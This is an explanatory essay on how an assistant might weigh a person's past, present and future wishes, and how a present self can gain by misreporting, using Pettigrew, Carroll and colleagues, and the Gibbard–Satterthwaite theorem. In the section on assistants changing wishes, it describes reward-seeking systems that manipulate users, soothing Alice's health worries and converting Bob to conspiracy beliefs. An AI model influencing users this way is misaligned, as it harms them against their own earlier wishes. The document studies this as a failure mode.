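# Strategic misreporting by a present self to an assistant that weighs a person's wishes across time

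## Why an assistant might weigh a person's wishes across time

People change their minds, and an AI assistant that works for someone over months or years has to choose which of their wishes to act on. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. The assistant must either override what she wants now or make her earlier request useless, since she made it for exactly this situation.

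The assistant could also give some weight to both Alices, the one who made the request and the one who wants the burger. That looks fairer, but it means the Alice who is talking can gain by distorting what she says. She might overstate how badly she wants the burger, or tell the assistant to ignore whatever she says about it tomorrow. This is strategic misreporting, and voters sometimes do the same when they rank candidates insincerely to get a better result.

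A time-slice, or self, is a person during one stretch of their life, with the wishes they hold then. The present self is the one now talking to the assistant, and the only one able to report at that moment. A report is what a self tells the assistant about its wishes, which may differ from the wishes themselves. A temporal aggregation rule turns the wishes of a person's several selves into one decision. "Always obey the latest instruction" and "always obey the first" are crude examples.

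### Choosing as a group of selves would

The most developed rule of this kind comes from philosophy and was meant for human decisions, not machines. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) collects cases in which a person's values shift between a choice and its consequences. One of them is close to Alice's. Fernando's pension scheme offers to send 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires, and he cannot reverse the decision if he opts in. He likes the idea now but expects that by retirement he will want the money to go to his children. Ordinary decision theory tells Fernando to act on his beliefs and values, which doesn't help much when his values will change over the decades.

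Pettigrew's answer is that a person should choose as a group would. He compares a person to a university, which was the same institution in 1925 and in 2018 although different people belonged to it. Whichever self exists at the moment acts as the group's chief executive and later hands the job to its successor. The chief executive may rely on its own beliefs, because every member of the group wants the most accurate beliefs available. But the other members would have a fair complaint if it used only its own values. So the values need averaging:

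U(a, s) = α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)

Here a is an option and s is one way things might turn out, including the values the person will come to have. Uᵢ(a, s) is how much the self at time i values that outcome, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The person then multiplies each U(a, s) by the probability of s if they choose a, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total.

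Some invented numbers show how this works for Alice. Suppose three selves have a view on tonight's dinner: the Alice who made the health request, Alice tonight, and the Alice of next month. They rate the burger at 0, 8 and 2, and a salad at 6, 3 and 7. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the burger scores 0 + 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 and the salad scores 1.2 + 1.5 + 2.1 = 4.8. Alice gets the salad, narrowly, even though the self with the largest weight wants the burger. (The sum only makes sense if an 8 from one Alice means as much as an 8 from another, which some philosophers dispute.)

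Pettigrew ties the weights to how closely two selves are connected. A past self gets weight if the present self benefits from its sacrifices, and any self gets weight by sharing memories, beliefs or values with the present one. In a later blog post summarising the view, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he adds that the present self may perhaps count its own values a bit more heavily, and admits that these duties leave "a lot of wiggle room". That wiggle room matters for an assistant because, in Alice's case, moving a tenth of the weight from next month's self to tonight's would put the burger ahead by 5.2 to 4.4.

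Pettigrew shows another problem with the rule, which is that its advice can depend on how finely the person describes the options. He imagines deciding whether to adopt a child, Sophie. If he distinguishes only between becoming her parent and not, adoption scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he also distinguishes between Sophie turning out to be an introvert and an extrovert, adoption scores 0 and not adopting scores 1, on the same beliefs and values. He argues that the problem is solvable. Still, it seems worse for an assistant than for someone deciding alone, since the person who describes the options to the assistant also has a stake in the answer. Carroll and colleagues raise a different worry, that a person who reassesses the weights at every new decision could end up with inconsistent plans, even if each set of weights is reasonable.

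### When the assistant can change the wishes

Pettigrew's person mostly foresees changes in their own values, but an assistant may cause such changes. Carroll and colleagues, computer scientists at Berkeley, continue Alice's story with an assistant whose training rewards her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health earns more reward than nagging her to eat well, so it soothes them. Alice ends up eating badly and happy with her assistant, though the Alice who made the original request would be horrified.

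To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues alter a standard machine learning model, the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the AI, the chances of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. The AI looks for the policy (a rule for how to act in each situation) with the highest expected total score. In the standard model, the reward function represents what the human wants and never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" the person could be in, and let the AI's actions change that state. A cognitive state covers moods and beliefs as well as preferences, and plays roughly the role that a self does here. They call the resulting model a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process.

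The paper's main example is Bob, whose AI system can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would make him a believer. Unconverted Bob gives a step 10 if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. Converted Bob gives 100 for conspiracy theories and −100 for being left alone. Suppose each Bob scores the steps he lives through. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20 and converting him earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100. A system that maximizes this total over three or more steps will therefore convert Bob, against the wishes he had when it started.

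Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, one of which lets each self score its own moments. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, helps show what goes wrong with several of these rules. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Left alone, he won't try. His assistant could motivate him to do it, but once he became a poet he would hate it.

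| Rule | Whose wishes count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each self scores the steps it lives through | The system converts Bob |
| Final reward | The last self scores everything | Earlier selves have no say, so manipulation pays even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The first self scores everything | The system holds people to old wishes, and it pushes Derek into poetry |
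| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help anyone improve on that course, and it still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each self scores its own steps, but the AI may not alter how the wishes develop | The AI does nothing in all five worked examples |
| Myopic reward | The present self scores the next step only | The system serves clickbait and pushes Derek |
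| Privileged reward | One chosen self, possibly an idealised one, scores everything | Somebody has to decide which self is the right one |
| ParetoUD | Every self can veto a policy that it rates below having no AI at all | The AI does nothing in four of the five examples |

The last rule is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt at a safe answer. A policy passes only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as an AI that does nothing. Among the policies that pass, the rule picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. This ensures that no self is harmed, but where selves disagree as sharply as the two Bobs do, only inaction passes. In the one example where the rule recommends acting, the assistant makes a man named Charlie more anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more water, which is not clearly a success either.

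They conclude that all eight rules either invite influence that people may not want or make the AI impractically cautious. The conclusion rests on tiny examples with numbers they chose, not on an impossibility theorem, and they say that a reader may object to their verdicts on which behaviour is acceptable. They don't discuss a weighted average with fixed weights under that name, but they would class any fixed mixture of reward functions as a privileged reward, with the same problem of justifying the choice.

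Carroll and colleagues give a stronger reason for doubt by comparing Bob with a woman named Diana. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, Diana doesn't want nudges, but when energised she always wants them, even for times when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and would at least consider nudging Diana, yet a rule based only on the scores must treat them alike. Carroll and colleagues accept the objection that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, but they doubt that anyone could reliably collect all of that information from people.

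The weighted average doesn't solve the problem of influence. Pettigrew imagines choosing between two set menus. One starts with a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet, followed by lemon sorbet. The other starts with a pill that makes him hate dark chocolate ice cream, followed by that ice cream. He says, sensibly, that he should take the first, because the self who eats the dessert will enjoy it. But an assistant that follows the same reasoning has a reason to create selves who are easy to please. Pettigrew's weights limit this somewhat, since a self with very different values from the present one gets less weight. Whether that is enough would depend on the numbers.

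### More recent work on assistants

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) look at people who form lasting attachments to AI companions and assistants. They ask whether such a system should cater to a user's immediate preferences or challenge them for the sake of long-term benefit, and how it should discount later well-being against present well-being. They don't offer a rule, but they suggest that a system might build in some friction so that users keep the abilities they would otherwise lose by relying on it. They also point out that a close relationship affects both what users want and how they judge what they get, which makes alignment "a non-stationary target".

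In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that ParetoUD is too cautious, because a rule that often recommends doing nothing is of little use for systems that will influence people anyway. They also complicate the picture of separate selves by arguing that a person holds several layers of preference at once, from passing urges through goals and commitments to abstract values. Alice may want the burger tonight and still hold the commitment behind her health request.

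Kanwal and Tran propose several limits on how an AI may change a person, rather than one rule for whose wishes win. One limit concerns conflict between the layers. Another requires that the person, judging by the preferences they end up with, not feel too much regret about what happened. This second test relies on the last self's judgment, which is what made the final-reward rule so open to manipulation. It does less damage as one limit among several, but an assistant that talked Alice out of caring about her health would still pass it. The paper sketches a framework, which Kanwal and Tran have not tested on anyone.

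### Who tells the assistant

Research in this area deals much more with how to weigh wishes than with how to find out what they are. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows each reward function and how the person moves between them. They defend this assumption by arguing that the problem stays hard even with full knowledge. That is a fair defence of their conclusion, but it leaves open where the knowledge comes from. This matters less for Pettigrew's decision-maker, who has to predict his future values but knows his present ones and has nobody to report them to. An assistant has to infer a person's preferences from behaviour, feedback and language because, as Kanwal and Tran note, those preferences are hidden from it.

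Carroll and colleagues discuss a closely related problem in an appendix. A critic might say that if natural Bob hated conversion, he would score it low enough to stop it. Over ten steps, with the numbers above, he would have to rate the first conversion step below −800 instead of −100. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores, natural Bob could lower his again, and the scores would never settle. They call this strategic voting between selves and say ruling it out seems far from trivial.

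With a real assistant the contest is more lopsided than that, because only the present self can speak when the assistant decides. For the other selves, the assistant has only old records and predictions. In the dinner example, the salad won by 0.2. If Alice says 9 tonight when the truth is 8, the burger scores 5.1 against the salad's 4.8 and the assistant orders it. Next month's Alice would rate that burger at 2, but she can object only after the meal.

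## What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says about one person's successive selves

Alice got her burger by inflating a number. If the assistant instead asked each self only to rank the options, there would be no number to inflate, but a self could still gain by lying about its ranking.

Nadia, an invented saver, can put her money towards a house deposit (D), a long trip (T) or a course (C). Her past self, who started saving, ranked them D, T, C, and the assistant expects her future self to agree. Her present self ranks them T, D, C. The assistant gives an option 2 points for each self that ranks it first, 1 point for each that ranks it second and none for last place. If options tie, the one her present self ranks higher wins.

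| | Deposit (D) | Trip (T) | Course (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past self: D, T, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Future self, as forecast: D, T, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Present self, honest: T, D, C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total with the honest report** | **5** | **4** | **0** |
| Present self, false: T, C, D | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total with the false report** | **4** | **4** | **1** |

If Nadia is honest, the deposit wins by 5 points to 4. If she pretends the deposit is what she wants least, it ties with the trip, and the trip wins the tie-break. She changes the result by ranking the trip's main rival lower, without exaggerating how much she wants to travel.

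Ways of counting votes that don't use points can also reward misreporting, as a set of lecture slides by Mehlhorn, Cembrano and Shahkarami (2025), *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, helps to show. Nine diners choose one dish, and the winner depends on the rule. Four rank salad, pizza, burger; three rank burger, pizza, salad; two rank pizza, burger, salad. If the dish with the most first places wins, they get salad. If they drop the dish with the fewest first places and count again, they get a burger, and if they use points, they get pizza. Under the first-places rule, the two pizza lovers can vote for the burger, which then beats salad, the dish they like least, by five to four. In a second group on the slides, which uses the points rule, pizza beats the burger by 12 to 11 but loses to it if the four burger lovers move pizza to the bottom of their lists.

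### The theorem

Theorists had suspected that no voting system could prevent strategic misreporting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975), in *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions*, independently proved this for every significant system that does not involve chance.

The theorem concerns rules that take a ranking without ties from each voter and return a single winner. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting their ranking, whatever the others report. It is dictatorial if the same voter always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes. The theorem is that if at least three outcomes are possible and voters may hold any ranking, every strategy-proof rule is dictatorial.

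Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, puts this in symbols. Let f be the rule, L = (L₁, …, Lₙ) the voters' rankings, and L₋ᵢ everyone's rankings except voter i's. Then f is strategy-proof if, for every voter i, all rankings L and any other ranking Lᵢ′ that i might report, one of two things holds:

f(Lᵢ′, L₋ᵢ) = f(L), or Lᵢ places f(L) above f(Lᵢ′, L₋ᵢ).

So a lie either changes nothing or makes things worse for the liar. Reny also requires f to be "onto", meaning that every option wins under some set of rankings.

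A dictatorial rule gives nobody a reason to lie, because the dictator gets what they ask for and nobody else's report has any effect. Applied to one person's successive selves, the theorem implies that when three or more outcomes are possible, any rule that weighs the selves against each other gives some self a reason to lie in some situation. The rules that avoid this are crude ones, such as "always obey the latest instruction" and "always obey the first". Nobody seems to have published a version of the theorem for one person's successive selves, so the step from voters to selves is an inference. How good an inference it is depends on the theorem's conditions, and the proof makes it easier to see why each one is needed.

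### Why the theorem holds

The proof is shorter with the idea of a menu. A self's menu is the set of outcomes it can bring about by changing its own report while the other selves' reports stay fixed. The menu therefore depends only on what the other selves report.

A rule is strategy-proof exactly when everyone always gets their favourite item from their menu. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, prove this for rules that match applicants to institutions, and credit the result to Hammond (1979). Their proof uses nothing specific to matching. If a self sometimes got less than its favourite item, it could gain by making a different report that led to that item. If it always gets its favourite item, it cannot gain by lying, because every report leads to something on the menu.

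Now suppose Nadia has only two selves, past and present, and her assistant uses a strategy-proof rule under which any of D, T and C can win.

If both selves put the same option first, that option wins. If the deposit wins under some pair of reports, it must be the past self's favourite item on its menu, so it still wins if the past self moves it to the top of its list. It also still wins if the present self then does the same. After that, both selves can reorder the rest of their lists in any way and the deposit will keep winning.

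If both selves rank one option above another, the lower one never wins. Suppose the course won although both ranked the deposit above it. Then the deposit can't be on the past self's menu, or the past self would have got it. So the past self could move the deposit to the top of its list and the course would still win. By the same reasoning, the present self could then do the same without changing the result. Both selves would then rank the deposit first and the course would win, which the previous step ruled out.

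An option that neither self ranks first never wins either. Suppose the past self puts the deposit first, the present self puts the trip first, and the course wins. Both selves must then rank the course second, since otherwise both would rank some other option above it. Given the present self's report, the past self can't get the deposit by changing its own report, because it prefers the deposit to the course and didn't get it. If the past self instead ranks the trip second and the course last, the course can't win, because both selves rank the trip above it, so the trip wins. By the same reasoning, if only the present self changes its report, ranking the deposit second and the course last, the deposit wins.

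If both selves change their rankings, the trip and the deposit must both win. Starting from the case where the trip won, the present self only reorders the options below its favourite, so the trip still wins. Starting from the case where the deposit won, the past self only reorders the options below its own favourite, so the deposit still wins. Only one option can win, so the course can't have won to begin with.

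It follows that a menu holds either one option or all three. Suppose the present self puts the trip first. The trip is on the past self's menu, because the past self could put it first too. If the menu also held the deposit but not the course, a past self that ranked the course first, the deposit second and the trip last would get the deposit, which neither self ranks first. A menu with the trip and the course but not the deposit fails in the same way. So the past self's menu holds either the trip alone, which gives it no say, or all three options, which lets it decide the outcome.

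The same self has all the say whatever lists the two selves report, so that self is the dictator. Suppose instead that the past self had all the say when the present self reports list X, and none when it reports list Y. Because there are three options, the past self's favourite can be one that is at the top of neither list. That favourite wins when the present self reports X, and the favourite on Y wins when it reports Y. The present self can therefore bring about more than one outcome, so its menu must contain every option and it must always get its favourite. But it doesn't get its favourite when it reports X, which is a contradiction.

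The early steps follow a proof by Arunava Sen, which Demuynck (2026) sets out in full in *Lecture 2*. Demuynck finishes the two-voter case by going through seven possibilities instead of using menus. For larger groups, he supposes that two voters always report the same ranking and treats them as one. The resulting rule has one voter fewer and is still strategy-proof, so if the theorem holds for smaller groups, this rule has a dictator. If the dictator is one of the other voters, that voter also dictates the original rule. If it is the merged pair, one of the two dictates the original rule alone.

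Reny's proof handles any number of voters at once. He starts with everyone ranking one option first and another last, raises the last-ranked option in one voter's ranking at a time, and shows that the voter whose change flips the result is the dictator. Almost the same steps prove Arrow's theorem, an older result about combining rankings into one collective ranking. Gibbard's original proof relied on Arrow's theorem, while Satterthwaite's was direct. Nipkow (2026), in *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's in a form that a computer can check, so there is little doubt about the mathematics.

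### Whether a person's selves meet the conditions

The last step of the proof needs a third option. With only two, a majority vote among the selves is strategy-proof, since voting for the option you like less can only help it win. Alice gained by lying even though her dinner had only two options, because the assistant asked for scores. If it had asked each self only to choose between burger and salad, and counted the answers with fixed weights, she could not have gained by lying.

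Few real requests have only two possible answers, though, and breaking a bigger question into yes-or-no questions doesn't stop the present self from gaining by misreporting. Suppose Nadia's present self prefers the deposit, then the trip, then the course. Her past self prefers the course, then the deposit, then the trip, and her future self prefers the trip, then the course, then the deposit. The assistant first holds a vote between the deposit and the trip, then one between the winner and the course. The deposit wins the first vote and loses the second, so the present self ends up with the course, its last choice. If the present self votes for the trip in the first round instead, the trip wins both votes and the present self gets its second choice.

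The theorem also assumes that any self might hold any ranking, which is too pessimistic in some settings. When the options lie along a line, such as how much to save each month, taking the middle wish can be safe from misreporting, as a later section explains. Gonczarowski and colleagues describe another setting, in which applicants take turns choosing from the remaining places. Nobody gains by lying, even though nobody dictates the whole result, because each applicant cares only about their own place.

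A person's selves could do something similar if each cared only about its own stretch of life. Each Alice would then choose her own dinners. But the Alice who made the health request did so because she cared about what later Alices would eat. Nadia's savings are a harder case, because money that one self spends is gone for all the others. The selves' wishes have some structure, which an assistant may be able to use in a narrow area like saving. That structure would be hard to rely on in an assistant that helps with everything, especially for people whose values may change as much as Pettigrew imagines.

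The theorem does not cover rules that leave part of the decision to chance, but Gibbard later extended the result to them. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) states that a strategy-proof rule of this kind that never picks an option everyone likes less than another must be equivalent to choosing a dictator at random. Returning to scores does not avoid the problem either, because Gibbard's more general 1973 theorem includes ballots on which voters grade the options, as Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* points out.

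Nipkow's version assumes finitely many voters and options, which is no obstacle if a life consists of a limited number of stretches.

Voting is the part of the theorem that fits successive selves least well. In an election, all voters submit their ballots before the count, but only Nadia's present self can speak before the assistant decides. The assistant has to take her past self's ballot from its records and fill in her future self's ballot itself. A later complaint from that future self might affect the next decision but can't undo this one.

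If the assistant uses what present Nadia tells it to guess what future Nadia will want, her present self determines two of the three ballots. Suppose her past self ranked D, T, C and the assistant assumes that her future self will share her present ranking of T, D, C. The trip then beats the deposit by 5 to 4, even if she reports her present ranking truthfully.

The theorem still applies, because it concerns the rule that turns rankings into an outcome, not who writes the ballots or when. But it guarantees only that some self could gain by lying, and that might be the future self, which isn't there to lie. Showing that the self now talking to the assistant has anything to gain requires a separate argument.

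### When only the present self can lie

Suppose nothing Nadia says now can change the record of the past or the forecast of the future. Her present self is then the only voter left, and the menu result applies to her directly. The rule is safe against misreporting by her present self if and only if she always gets her favourite option from a menu that her report can't alter. Others have used menus to analyse group decisions in general, including votes. In *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025), a voter whose vote makes no difference in a yes-or-no ballot has a one-item menu. Treating the present self as the only voter with a menu is an inference from that work.

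In the savings example, the past and future selves together give the deposit 4 points, the trip 2 and the course none. Whatever Nadia reports, the course can't get more than 2 points, so it can't win. Her menu is the two outcomes she can bring about, the deposit and the trip. She prefers the trip, but an honest report gets her the deposit, so she gains by lying.

The assistant could remove her reason to lie by letting her choose freely between the two options. She would then take the trip, which is what lying would have got her, so her other selves would be no better off. To protect them, the assistant has to remove the trip from her options, and it must base that decision only on their ballots.

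A menu can range from a single item, which gives the present self no say, to every option, in which case the assistant simply obeys. Between these extremes, the assistant could remove any option that both other selves rank last, or keep only the options that at least one of them ranks first. In Alice's case, it could remove unhealthy food because of her earlier request and let her choose anything else. Under these rules the present self isn't a dictator, but it still can't gain by lying.

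They are also easy to explain. Gonczarowski and colleagues note that people often misreport their wishes even when a rule is strategy-proof, possibly because they don't realise that lying can't help. The researchers suggest showing each person their menu and then promising them their favourite item from it. An assistant can do this by listing the options and asking which one the person wants.

The hard part is keeping the menu independent of the report, because much of what an assistant knows about a person's future wishes comes from talking to their present self. If Alice describes tonight's craving as a lasting change of heart, and the assistant revises its forecast of what she will want next month, the menu changes too and she again has a reason to lie.

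### Every self has its turn

Menus do not avoid the theorem's problem once the assistant takes instructions from more than one self, because each past self was once the present one and could have lied to the assistant then.

Suppose there are three options, A, B and C. The past self vetoes one, and the present self picks from the other two. The past self ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, and the present self ranks them B, A, C. If the past self honestly vetoes C, its least favourite, the present self picks B. But if the past self pretends that B is its least favourite and vetoes that, the present self picks A, which is the past self's first choice.

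The present self can't gain by lying here, because it gets its favourite from a menu that it doesn't control, but the past self, whose report sets the menu, can. The theorem implies that at least one of them can gain by lying, since any of the three options can win and neither self always gets its favourite.

The lie is risky because the past self has to guess what the present self will want. Suppose the present self ranks the options C, B, A. After an honest veto of C it would pick B, but after a false veto of B it would pick C, the past self's last choice. If the past self values its options at 2, 1 and 0, and gives probability p to the ranking B, A, C and 1 − p to C, B, A, then lying is worth 2p on average and honesty is worth 1. The past self should therefore lie if it thinks p is greater than 1/2. People can often predict their own weaknesses with more confidence than that. For example,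 someone who has ordered takeaway every Friday for a year can predict fairly well what they will want next Friday.

The assistant could prevent this by ignoring past selves' requests when it sets the menu, but then those selves would have no say, and the assistant would need another basis for the menu. If it does use past requests, the present self has influence too, because what it tells the assistant today becomes part of the record that limits tomorrow's self.

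### Letting different selves settle different questions

In *A Comment on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem*, Sandroni and Sandroni (2025) examine another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. They consider a rule that picks an option from every possible list, not just from one. Economists usually expect such choices to be consistent. If someone picks the burger from a list of burger, salad and soup, they should still pick it when the soup is unavailable. Sandroni and Sandroni allow some violations of this principle, and prove that there are then rules with no dictator that nobody can manipulate.

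One of these rules lets one voter decide whenever there are exactly two options and another decide whenever there are more. For Alice, last month's self might choose between any two dishes, and tonight's self might choose from longer lists. She then gets salad if the list is burger and salad, but the burger if the restaurant also has soup. Neither self can gain by lying, because each fully controls its own lists and has no control over the other's. The proof assumes that each voter judges the lists separately, so if two patterns of choice differ on only one list, the voter prefers the pattern with the better pick from that list.

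This doesn't help an assistant much, because the person talking to it usually has some control over the list. Tonight's Alice can change it just by asking whether there is soup. The mathematics takes the lists as given, but in a conversation the present self can misreport them too. A split that is harder to manipulate might give each self a fixed kind of question to decide, such as money for one and meals for another, though no published work seems to have tried that with a person's selves.

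Another of their rules resembles the veto. One voter chooses from every shorter list, and a second voter then chooses from the full list, but only among options that keep the whole pattern of choices within the allowed degree of inconsistency. Sandroni and Sandroni claim only that this rule limits manipulation. They prove that neither voter can manipulate any single list, but the first voter still seems free to choose insincerely from the short lists to change which options the second can choose.

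### How often, and how much it matters

The theorem guarantees that a non-dictatorial rule with three or more possible outcomes can be manipulated in at least one situation. It doesn't show how common such situations are. It also doesn't measure harm, since it deals only in rankings. "Manipulation" is a neutral technical term in this field. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses it to mean strategically misreporting one's preferences.

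Nadia's rule is small enough to count the cases by hand. If her present ranking stays at T, D, C, her past and future selves can each hold any of six rankings, which makes 36 combinations. In 25 of them she gets the trip by being honest, partly because she wins ties. In 7 she doesn't get the trip, and no lie would get her a better result. In the remaining 4 she gains by lying, so she would have a reason to lie one time in nine if all the combinations were equally likely.

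But they aren't equally likely. In one of the four, her past and future selves agree on the deposit and her present self prefers the trip. This is ordinary temptation, and it may be exactly when someone would want an assistant to weigh their wishes across time. For a person who is often in that position, one in nine is much too low an estimate.

In all four cases, the option Nadia gets by lying scores one point less on the honest rankings than the option it replaces. Points don't measure how much worse one option is than another, so a one-point loss could mean a slightly worse dinner or a lost house. Her lie might even lead to the better decision despite the lower score, for example if the trip were her last chance to see her grandmother and her other selves only slightly preferred the deposit.

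## When a report of one's own wishes is false

Alice and Nadia both knew what they wanted and told the assistant something else. But people can also be wrong about their own wishes, and some of what they tell an assistant is an order, which can't be true or false. The assistant may struggle to tell these cases apart because the words can be identical. Suppose Alice says she really needs a burger tonight and won't regret it. She could be doing any of four things.

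### Four ways to ask for a burger

She may be exaggerating on purpose, as she was when she said 9 instead of 8. To do that, she has to guess that the assistant weighs her wishes against those of her other selves and that a higher number will help.

Pettigrew considers this worry for his own theory and sets it aside, because his rule averages the values that the selves really hold, which he thinks leaves no room for tactical voting. An assistant works from reports, so it can't rely on that. Pettigrew does notice that a self might get its way without lying, by changing its own wishes. In his example, someone choosing among five careers now ranks police officer first and librarian second, but his two equally likely future selves both rank librarian first. With 5 points for a first place down to 1 for a last, averaged over present and future, librarian beats police officer by 4.5 to 4.25. If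 he could make himself hate the library enough to rank librarian last, its average would fall to 3 and he would join the police. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this at will. It seems easier with food. Alice could look at pictures of burgers until she wants one at 9, which would make her report true.

She may instead believe what she says and be wrong. Hungry people tend to expect their later selves to be hungry too, which economists call projection bias. Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior*, give the standard formula, due to Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin. If k is the strength of the bias, between 0 and 1, then:

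predicted value = (1 − k) × value in the later state + k × value in the present state

Suppose Alice is very hungry on Thursday night and orders Saturday's lunch. A pizza would be worth 8 to her now, but only 2 on Saturday, after a late breakfast. A salad is worth 4 to her whether or not she is hungry. With k at 0.5, she predicts that the pizza will be worth 5 on Saturday, so she orders it. Her report matches what she believes, but on Saturday she will want the salad.

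The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for a week later. Some workers were hungry when they chose and others were full, and the snack was due at a time when they would be either hungry or full. On the day, the researchers pretended to have lost the list and asked everyone again. Workers whose hunger had changed between the two choices switched snacks more often, and the researchers concluded that these workers had projected their present hunger onto the future.

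Krügel and Uhl doubt that a worker with a full stomach who picks an apple for a hungry afternoon has necessarily mispredicted what he will want. He may know that he will want chocolate and be trying to stop himself from having it. They call this a sympathy gap, as opposed to the empathy gap of someone who mispredicts the later wish. To tell the two apart, the researchers who ran the snack study would have had to offer workers a way to make their first choice binding and see who declined. Krügel and Uhl also argue that error becomes less plausible with repetition, because someone who keeps ordering the wrong lunch can learn from past disappointments. If they are right, an assistant should find it easier to believe that Alice is honestly mistaken about a once-in-a-lifetime holiday than about her usual Friday takeaway.

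Alice may also be giving an order. When she says "I'm the one eating, so get the burger," she is claiming that tonight's self has the right to decide. Whether or not that claim is justified, it isn't a report of how much she wants a burger, and it's unclear how a rule that averages wishes should handle it. If the assistant treats a forceful order as a sign of a strong wish, Alice will learn that giving orders works as well as exaggerating.

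Finally, she may misreport for the sake of later Alices, by playing down a craving that she thinks she shouldn't indulge. This can make the assistant count the later selves twice. Suppose that one night she rates the burger 10 and everything else is as before. The burger then scores 5.6 against the salad's 4.8, so she should get it. Out of concern for next month's Alice, she reports the midpoint between her own ratings and that Alice's, which is 6 for the burger and 5 for the salad. The salad now wins by 5.8 to 3.6, although a rule that counted each Alice once would have given her the burger. Her answer was false if the assistant asked what she would enjoy tonight, but it may have been honest if the assistant asked what she wanted all things considered.

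### Measuring how strongly someone wants something

Saying 9 instead of 8 is an overstatement only if an 8 means something definite. Pettigrew measures the strength of a wish by the risks a person would take for it, a method that goes back to Ramsey and to von Neumann and Morgenstern. The person's worst and best outcomes get any two numbers, as long as the best gets the higher one. To place an outcome in between, one finds the gamble between best and worst that the person considers exactly as good. Suppose tonight's Alice has burger, soup and salad in mind:

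| What she reports | Burger | Soup | Salad | Chance of a burger, with salad otherwise, that equals soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her honest ratings | 8 | 5 | 3 | 40% |
| Only the burger raised | 9 | 5 | 3 | 33% |
| Everything doubled | 16 | 10 | 6 | 40% |

The second report implies that Alice would swap the soup for a 35% chance of a burger. She wouldn't, so her choices could show that the report is false. No choice of hers could contradict the third report, because the doubled numbers describe her own preferences exactly as accurately as the originals. But if the assistant puts them into the weighted average, the burger beats the salad by 8.6 to 6.3, just as if it had doubled the weight it gives her. Her numbers can be too high only relative to a scale she shares with the other Alices.

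Pettigrew considers several ways to build such a scale and rejects most of them. The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself in each person's position and comparing the positions. That should be easier with one's own selves than with strangers, but the hardest choices involve selves that are difficult to imagine, such as the parent one might become. Another proposal gives everyone's worst outcome 0 and everyone's best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining worse tortures. Each new torture becomes the 0 and raises the score of a lemon ice cream, though he doesn't want the ice cream any more than before. An assistant using this rule would also be easy to fool, because Alice could widen the gap between the scores for burger and salad by not mentioning anything better or worse than those two.

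A third proposal looks for things that both selves value equally. Pettigrew tests it on Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer and expects police work to make her value conformity more. She might expect to like chocolate ice cream as much as ever, but the value of eating it depends on the life in which she eats it, and she would value life as a police officer more highly after joining than she does now. At most, the ice cream adds the same amount of value to each life, which fixes the size of a unit on the scale but not the position of zero.

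For Alice's dinner, only the size of a point matters, because the same selves exist whatever she eats. Aneri's choice determines which future self she will have, so the zero point matters too. In Pettigrew's example, present Aneri rates the police 3 and conservation 5. If she becomes a conservation officer, her values will stay the same, but if she joins the police, she will come to rate the police 10 and conservation 1. With equal weights on present and future, the police scores 6.5 and conservation 5. Taking 4 points off both of her future police self's ratings leaves the gap between them unchanged but lowers the police's score to 4.5, below conservation's.

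Pettigrew's own solution, which he calls matching intervals, compares a change in one's values with a gap between two outcomes. Suppose Alice tonight rates a burger at 8, salad at 3, plain rice at 2 and no dinner at −1. She judges that by next month a burger will lose as much value for her as the current gap between a burger and plain rice, so it will fall from 8 to 2. She also judges that salad will gain as much as the current gap between salad and no dinner, so it will rise from 3 to 7. These two judgments put her future values on the same scale as her current ones. Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable to ask of people, since they only have to compare differences and never have to sense the absolute strength of a desire.

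It works less well for an assistant, because tonight's Alice makes both judgments. If she says the burger will lose only its lead over pasta, which she rates at 6, next month's burger is worth 6 instead of 2. The burger then wins by 5.8 to 4.8, even though she hasn't changed her own ratings.

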